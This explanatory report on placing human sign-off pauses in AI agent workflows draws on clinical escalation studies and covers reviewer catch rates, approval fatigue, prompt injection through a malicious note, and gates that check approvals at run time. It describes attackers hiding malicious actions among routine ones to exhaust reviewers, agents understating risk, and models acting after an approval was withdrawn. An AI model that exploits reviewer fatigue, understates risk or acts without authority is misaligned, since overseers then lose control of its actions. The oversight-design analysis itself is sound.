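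A checklist helped the agents on DeputyBench much more, but the people who wrote the checklist already knew which conditions decided each task. The airway index lists factors that only raise or lower the odds. A planning checklist should therefore help a company more when a rule determines whether a step needs sign-off than when the need depends on many weak signs.

Some anaesthetists now put less weight on prediction. The editorial *Difficult Airway Management: From the Power of Prediction to the Art of Management* (Heidegger and Pandit, 2025) cites a study of four British hospitals in which staff predicted difficulty for about 4,100 of 61,000 patients, or 6.7%. The Danish figures were about 0.5% in the first study and 2.73% in the trial departments that continued as usual. The comparison is rough because the British figure covers difficult airways in general, but experts seem to use quite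 different thresholds for the same kind of warning. The Danish researchers concluded that anaesthetists must always be prepared for unexpected difficulties, and companies need run-time gates on unflagged steps for the same reason.

### Predicting how much supervision a trainee needs

Medical supervisors make forecasts about people as well as procedures. In an entrustment decision, a supervisor judges how much supervision a trainee needs for a particular task, such as examining a patient. The judgement may be about the trainee's next attempt or the one the supervisor has just watched.

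In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors made the first kind of judgement about medical students. They rated how far they would trust each student with a skill at the next patient encounter, from level 1 (not at all) to level 5 (unsupervised), or said they were unable to evaluate the student. At one of the middle levels, for example, the student would work without the supervisor in the room but have all findings double-checked. Sign-off forecasts usually allow only stopping or carrying on, but a company could add a middle option, such as letting the agent draft the emails and having someone check them before they go out.

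Retrospective scales record the help a trainee received or needed on one occasion. *“Languaging” tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* describes the Ottawa scale for surgeons. Its lowest rating, 1, means the supervisor had to take over the task, and its highest, 5, means the supervisor did not need to be there.

The two judgements can differ even when the same supervisor makes both. Suppose a trainee gives an anaesthetic and nothing goes wrong. The supervisor did not need to be there, so she gives a retrospective rating of 5. She may still want to be in the room next time, because she hasn't seen how the trainee would handle a severe allergic reaction.

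*Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* found disagreements of this kind when it compared trainees' ratings of themselves with their supervisors' ratings. Some supervisors had considered complications that could have happened but didn't, while the trainees had not thought of them. The form's wording may have contributed, because the question "What level of supervision does the trainee require for THIS case overall?" could refer either to the case just finished or to a similar one in future. The trainees may also not have known about the possible complications, and so overestimated how safely they could manage later cases.

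An agent's approval log covers only past work. If a reviewer has approved fifty batches of refunds unchanged, that is good evidence about ordinary batches but little evidence about a batch with conflicting contracts, if none of the fifty had any. The study also suggests a limit to self-assessment, since trainees and agents can't allow for problems they have never heard of. Entrustment decisions avoid this by leaving the forecast to someone more experienced.

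### Why trainees delay calling for help

Trainees may also recognise that they need help and still not ask. In *'It's a Cultural Expectation...' The Pressure on Medical Trainees to Work Independently*, Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009) describe trainees as reluctant to ask unless they believe help is absolutely necessary. According to *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a synthesis of earlier research, trainees worry that if they make an inappropriate request, they will lose their supervisor's trust, their independence or their reputation, or get a bad evaluation. They are less likely to ask when supervisors are impatient or complain about earlier calls.

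According to the synthesis, a supervisor's impatience may matter only when it isn't clear whether to call. A trainee will call about a cardiac arrest however irritable the supervisor is, but may well hesitate over a patient who looks slightly worse than an hour ago. This fits the earlier calculation of when an agent benefits from understating risk, in which a modest penalty for interruptions changed the agent's reports on doubtful steps but not on obvious ones.

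Nurses in *We Don’t Want to Cry Wolf* described a related difficulty in calling an emergency team after a doctor had dismissed their concern, and one wondered whether she was going behind the doctor's back. Besides social pressure, staff shortages and poor understanding of when to call contribute to missed calls, according to *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, a review of interview studies.

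#### Mandatory triggers for surgeons

*Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009) suggests that whether junior surgeons call a senior surgeon may depend more on whether they think the call is necessary than on how the senior surgeon reacts. Researchers identified 80 critical events at four Harvard teaching hospitals, and junior surgeons had not told the senior surgeon about 26 of them (33%). The junior surgeons reported that every senior surgeon they did contact was receptive, but they considered contact unnecessary for safe care in 61 of the 80 events.

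The senior surgeon changed the patient's treatment in 18 of the 54 events that the surgeons discussed. These totals don't prove that the junior surgeons were wrong about when contact was necessary, because all 18 changes could have been among the other 19 events, where they did consider it necessary.

The hospitals then made the calls mandatory. MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication*, a conference report, lists the triggers, which include a transfer to intensive care, an unplanned blood transfusion, a medication error that requires treatment, a junior surgeon's own concern, and a nurse's request to contact the senior surgeon. The rules applied at any hour, and each specialty could define what counted as a significant change.

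*A Policy-based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns in Inpatient Surgical Care* (Arriaga, Elbardissi and colleagues, 2011) describes hospitals that gave junior surgeons a pocket card and periodic reminders. The share of critical events that the junior surgeons did not report to a senior surgeon fell from 33% (26 of 80) to 2% (1 of 47). Contacting a senior surgeon changed the treatment in about a third of cases, so the senior surgeons' involvement was often useful.

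There was no control group, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. Still, the fall is large, and a mandatory trigger plausibly removes much of the embarrassment of calling, because a junior surgeon who has to report every transfusion doesn't look incompetent when she reports one.

The Australian hospitals also had written triggers, yet staff there made only about a quarter of the required calls. One likely reason is that the triggers were too common. About a quarter of the Australian audits contained a trigger, whereas the Harvard list focused on events that most surgeons would recognise as serious. If so, companies should keep their lists of mandatory sign-offs short enough that people still take each request seriously.

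### How agents differ from clinicians

Clinicians are personally accountable for deciding not to consult anyone. Washington's nursing regulator expects nurses to use prudent judgement even when they follow a standing order exactly, and to be competent in every procedure it covers. A nurse who ignores an obvious danger may lose her licence. An AI agent has no professional licence, so a company can't rely on professional duty to make up for gaps in the rules it gives the agent.

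Training also makes the open-ended triggers in clinical protocols workable. "Call if you are concerned" is a useful instruction for an experienced nurse, and the Nottingham figures suggest that nurses who act on concern identify cases the score misses. The same instruction is useful to an agent only if the agent can recognise trouble, and the company has to test how well it does so.

Concern for their reputation can make clinicians more or less likely to call for help. A trainee may delay a call because she fears looking incompetent, but colleagues will also remember a patient who died because she didn't call. Agents don't normally carry a reputation from one job to the next, so the hospital studies aren't evidence that agents avoid asking for help.

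A harness can also hold a payment until someone approves it, whereas a hospital policy can't stop a nurse from seeing a score of 5 and carrying on without calling anyone. The low call rates in hospitals therefore don't imply that agents will skip sign-offs that a gate enforces. They are more relevant to steps where the agent has to decide whether to ask.

Agents may be able to forecast the need for sign-off better than the anaesthetists forecast difficult intubations. Difficult intubations are rare, and their causes may not be visible from outside, whereas an agent can often tell from the plan alone that a step is a payment and that payments need approval. Difficult intubations are more like steps such as the refund calculation, where the need for sign-off depends on something an ordinary check may not reveal.

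## Using forecasts to decide where an agent pauses

Whether an agent should stop for a person depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. A 5% chance of a wrong payment may justify an interruption when a 30% chance of a clumsy email does not. Neither interruption helps much if the reviewer approves everything.

### The pause rule

For a single step, let

- p be the chance that the step is harmful
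- L be the loss if a harmful step runs
- r be the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful step
- c be the cost of asking, including her time and the delay

If the agent carries on, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the company pays c and still loses p(1 − r)L on average, because the reviewer misses some harmful steps. Asking is cheaper when c + p(1 − r)L < pL, which simplifies to

p × L × r > c

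If a step has a 5% chance of causing a $2,000 loss, a perfect reviewer would save $100 on average. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful steps would save 0.05 × $2,000 × 0.136 = $13.60, so pausing is worthwhile if asking costs $5. A reviewer who catches only 5% would save $5, and pausing would just break even. Both catch rates come from a study of Claude Code described below.

In this rule, p is the chance that a step is harmful, not the forecast chance that it will need sign-off. The refunds had a sign-off forecast of 0.95 because company policy requires a signature, but the chance that they are harmful might be only 0.02. Using 0.95 as p would value the pause at $258 instead of $5.44. The refunds have to wait for a signature regardless of the result, so the rule is useful only for steps where the company can choose whether to pause.

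A forecast of need by benefit doesn't fit the formula either, because it gives the chance that a review would improve the outcome, which already includes the chance that the reviewer notices the problem. The company should multiply that forecast by L alone, since multiplying by r as well would count that chance twice.

The rule also leaves out the cost of blocking harmless steps. If the reviewer blocks 10% of harmless steps and each costs $20 to sort out, the pause costs another 0.95 × 0.10 × $20 = $1.90. The reviewer who catches 5% would then lose the company money.

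### How often reviewers catch a dangerous step

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. In this mode a classifier checks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

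The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

That decline is better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, because most prompts probably concern safe commands. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have also either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A company that asks for approval too often may therefore end up with no human check at all.

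Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate doesn't mean that they review plans more accurately. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design, or approve one that contains a dangerous step. To measure r for plan review, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as the vendor did with prompts.

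Anthropic is reporting on its own product, in an announcement that argues for the new default. The testers worked in a practice environment, and developers may take more care with their own code. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, the company also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

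The experiment also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. Auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the $2,000 example, the extra human check would cost $5 and save about 57 cents. It would be worth paying for only if the possible loss exceeded about $17,500.

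Asking people may be more useful when the doubt is about what they meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines dangerous actions that the classifier missed in real sessions. In most of them, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change. That request didn't make clear whether Claude was allowed to overwrite the project's history, which the user could have answered in a few seconds.

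### How current products place pauses

Developers can decide where an agent pauses by attaching a fixed rule to each tool, having a model judge each action, or having the user review the plan. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. Users of the commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control. For example, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance.

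Magentic-UI uses all three methods. Its plans can assign a step to the user, which in effect predicts that a person will have to act at that step. The prediction is yes-or-no and covers only whether the agent will need help, not how likely it is to need consent. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments.

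Waypoint relies on plan review, and its plans mark the results that only a person can judge. In the 16 plans that Felder and colleagues collected, 49 of the 210 success criteria were of this kind. Reviewing and revising the plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 minutes in the agents' own plan modes.

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without asking. A classifier judges most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The agent usually looks for a safer approach after a block, and the user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

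OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for developers, pauses when the model calls a tool that the developer has marked for approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that the kit ties the decision to that particular call and its inputs. The reviewer gets no advance notice, because the call has to exist before anyone can approve it.

| System | What causes a pause | Forecast recorded for each step? |
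|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | Plan approval, fixed labels and a model's judgement | No probability, but a step can name the user |
| Waypoint | Plan approval | No probability, but criteria can require human judgement |
| Claude Code | Plan approval in plan mode, permission rules, repeated blocks by the classifier | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A call to a tool marked for approval | No |

### Spacing checks through a long task

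The pause rule treats each step separately, but an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a model that schedules checks across a whole plan. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually searched the agent's history for the first mistake, explained how to fix it and waited while the agent redid the work from there.

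The model needs each step's chance of success and the time each of these activities takes. If the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [find + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

Here V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step k, and the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. A program works backwards from the end of the plan and chooses the checks that minimise the total expected time.

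Suppose each of ten steps takes 20 seconds and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. If she also checks after step 5, it has to redo four. The extra check saves 100 seconds of repeated work here, so it is worthwhile if such mistakes are common enough that the average time saved exceeds the time spent checking.

Forty-eight people from a university tested the schedule on simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. It cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds with a check only at the end to 229 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred it. The time fell by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late.

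The study supports checking during a task, but it doesn't show that step-by-step forecasts help. Every step of a given task had the same assumed chance of success, and the only comparison was with a single check at the end. Evenly spaced checks might have worked as well.

The model accounts only for time, and it assumes that users recognise every error they check, which most of Anthropic's testers did not. An agent can redo a calculation but may be unable to recover a payment, and Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. Overconfident agents would also schedule too few checks. One remedy is to update the estimated success rate as results come in. If past data count as nine successes and one failure, the estimate is 0.90. After three more successes and two failures, it falls to 12/15 = 0.80, and the program can reschedule the remaining checks.

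### A reviewer who tires

If each request makes a reviewer less attentive, adding pauses can reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a reviewer who is perfect for her first C requests and then gets worse. After ℓ requests, her chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches 60% after 45 requests and 20% from request 65 onwards. Turan applied this model to 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. An automatic guard scored each action's risk and sent actions above a threshold to the reviewer.

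| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything for review is never the safest policy in this study, but that result follows largely from the assumption that reviewers' attention declines. The study didn't measure any real reviewers. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they caught only about 17% near the start, so it is very optimistic to assume that a fresh reviewer catches everything.

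Turan also measured how much three reviewers agreed about which actions were risky. Agreement was moderate, at 0.52, but the reviewers were all simulated by a language model playing cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded characters. The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. This shows how much a model's instructions can change its labels, but it doesn't measure how much real reviewers disagree.

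A company can allow for fatigue by adding it to c. In Anthropic's experiment, r fell by about 0.12 over some 50 prompts, or roughly 0.0024 per prompt if the decline was steady and the prompts caused it. Suppose 20 risky steps remain in a session, each with an expected loss of $100. One more prompt now would add 20 × $100 × 0.0024 = $4.80 to the harm that the reviewer later fails to catch, which raises c from $5 to $9.80.

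An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying a malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 filler actions. A guard that sent 26% let no attacks through until there were about 100 filler actions.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer may also miss a harmful step because the approval prompt leaves out relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, but the prompt doesn't show that the file contains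 data the user wanted to keep private.

The researchers tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six harmful requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
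| Exact action, user's original limits and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt described what the action would do, given the earlier steps, and linked this description to the evidence. For the invoices, it explained that the attachment came from raw rows and would go to the auditor, but left the reviewer to decide whether that was acceptable.

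Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from organising those facts is uncertain, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the organised version.

The pause rule's r rose from 0.45 with the short description to 0.76 with the last prompt. A pause on a step with an expected loss of $100 would therefore save $76 instead of $45, and would take about 17 seconds more of the reviewer's time. These rates are much higher than in Anthropic's experiment, probably in part because half the requests were harmful and the volunteers knew their job was to judge the requests. A reviewer who sees one harmful request in a hundred may do much worse, so a company has to measure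 r with its own reviewers and prompts.

### Why early approvals go stale

Approvals collected before work starts may be inadequate, even if a forecast has identified the likely pauses. An approval of "issue refunds" at plan time can't cover an exact list of payments, because the list doesn't exist yet. The agent may also depart from its plan, and the facts behind an approval may change before the agent acts.

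Approvals in deployed products have failed in two ways. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 cases, the product ran something the approval hadn't covered, such as a command with arguments that the prompt hadn't displayed. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one of these, the product ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it.

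Agents can't be relied on to notice when an approval no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which someone withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, partway through the work. The instructions allowed the agent to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. With no signal of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. A timely notice cut these counts to 1 and 0. A tool for checking the approval's status cut GPT's count to 2 but Sonnet's only to 22, as Sonnet often didn't use it.

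The remedy is to check the approval at the moment the action takes effect. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose that a separate component hold the password or key for the action, so that the agent can't bypass the check. The component acts only if four conditions hold:

- The work has passed through an approval that the plan requires for that route.
- The reviewer decided under the same version of the company's policy and records.
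- The item is identical to the one she approved.
- Any reuse of an earlier decision, or any automatic approval, meets the policy's conditions and has its own new record.

Santos-Grueiro's design also requires a single approval to satisfy every condition. Suppose a manager approves version 1 of the refund list, then approves version 2 but later withdraws the second approval. A check that tests each condition separately might allow the payments, because the first approval is still in force and the second matches the current list. If separate services handle approvals and payments, the approval service can issue a single-use permit that soon expires.

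Reusing old approvals could save reviewers time, but how much depends heavily on the type of work. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 past decisions and reused an earlier one only when the recorded context matched exactly. This would have avoided 0.9% of code reviews, 16.8% of translation reviews and 72.0% of decisions about writing suggestions. But overall, 27.6% of the resulting writing decisions differed from what the person had decided. A rule that skipped review of supposedly low-risk translations disagreed with the human decision in about 63% of the extra cases it skipped. These results were reconstructed from old records, so they don't show how well the design would prevent unauthorised actions in use.

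### Combining forecasts, revisions and a gate

A company can use forecasts made at planning time to prepare reviewers, revise those forecasts as facts come in, and still check every action independently. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, but the refund example shows how it could work.

1. At plan time, a separate forecaster estimates for each step the chance that policy requires sign-off, the chance that the step is harmful and the possible loss. It adds a line for unlisted steps. The harness stores these estimates and sets a pause wherever policy requires one or p × L × r exceeds c.
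2. During the run, the forecaster revises the estimates after each important result. A higher estimate can add a pause, but a lower one can't remove a pause without the reviewer's agreement, because agents may have an incentive to understate risk.
3. Before each action, a run-time gate checks the exact action against company policy and any approval. It doesn't read the agent's explanations or relax its checks because a forecast was low.

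Suppose policy requires sign-off for payments and tax entries, and asking for it costs $5. The company planted errors in practice requests and its reviewer caught half of them, so r = 0.5. The other numbers are invented.

| Step | Does policy require sign-off? | p | L | p × L × r | Planned pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read billing records | No | 0.01 | $100 | $0.50 | No |
| 2. Work out who was overcharged | No | 0.08 | $2,000 | $80 | Yes |
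| 3. Correct customer records | No | 0.05 | $100 | $2.50 | No |
| 4. Issue refunds | Yes | 0.02 | $2,000 | $20 | Yes |
| 5. Email customers | No | 0.05 | $300 | $7.50 | Yes |
| 6. Post an internal summary | No | 0.02 | $200 | $2 | No |

The unlisted line gives a 0.15 chance that some other step will need sign-off. The reviewer can now expect at least three requests and perhaps a fourth.

The original forecasts missed step 2, but the pause rule adds a pause there because a wrong list could cost $2,000. Even with r = 0.05, the pause would be worth $8. The harness places the pause after the agent has drawn up the list but before anything uses the list.

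While working on the list, the agent finds that the two contracts conflict, and the forecaster raises p from 0.08 to 0.50. The reviewer sees both clauses and the refunds that each reading would produce, and decides which contract applies. Her decision makes the emails less likely to go to the wrong customers, so p for step 5 falls to 0.02 and the pause there is now worth only $3. The harness gives her the option to remove that pause, but she keeps it because she wants to read the emails.

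At step 4 she signs an exact list of forty refunds totalling $2,400. The gate compares each payment with the signed list as the agent sends it. If the agent changes an amount or tries to pay a customer twice, the gate stops the payment.

The forecaster rated the internal summary low-risk. But the gate stops the agent from posting it, because the gate's records show that the summary includes customer names from the billing records and that outside contractors can read the channel. The reviewer asks the agent to remove the names. The gate also stops the unplanned tax entry, because policy requires sign-off for it.

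The gate would not have caught the contract problem at step 2, and the forecast didn't flag the tax entry. The reviewer handles five requests in all. If the agent had asked separately about each of the forty refunds and forty emails, she would have faced at least 80. Anthropic's testers were catching only about one dangerous command in twenty after far fewer requests than that.
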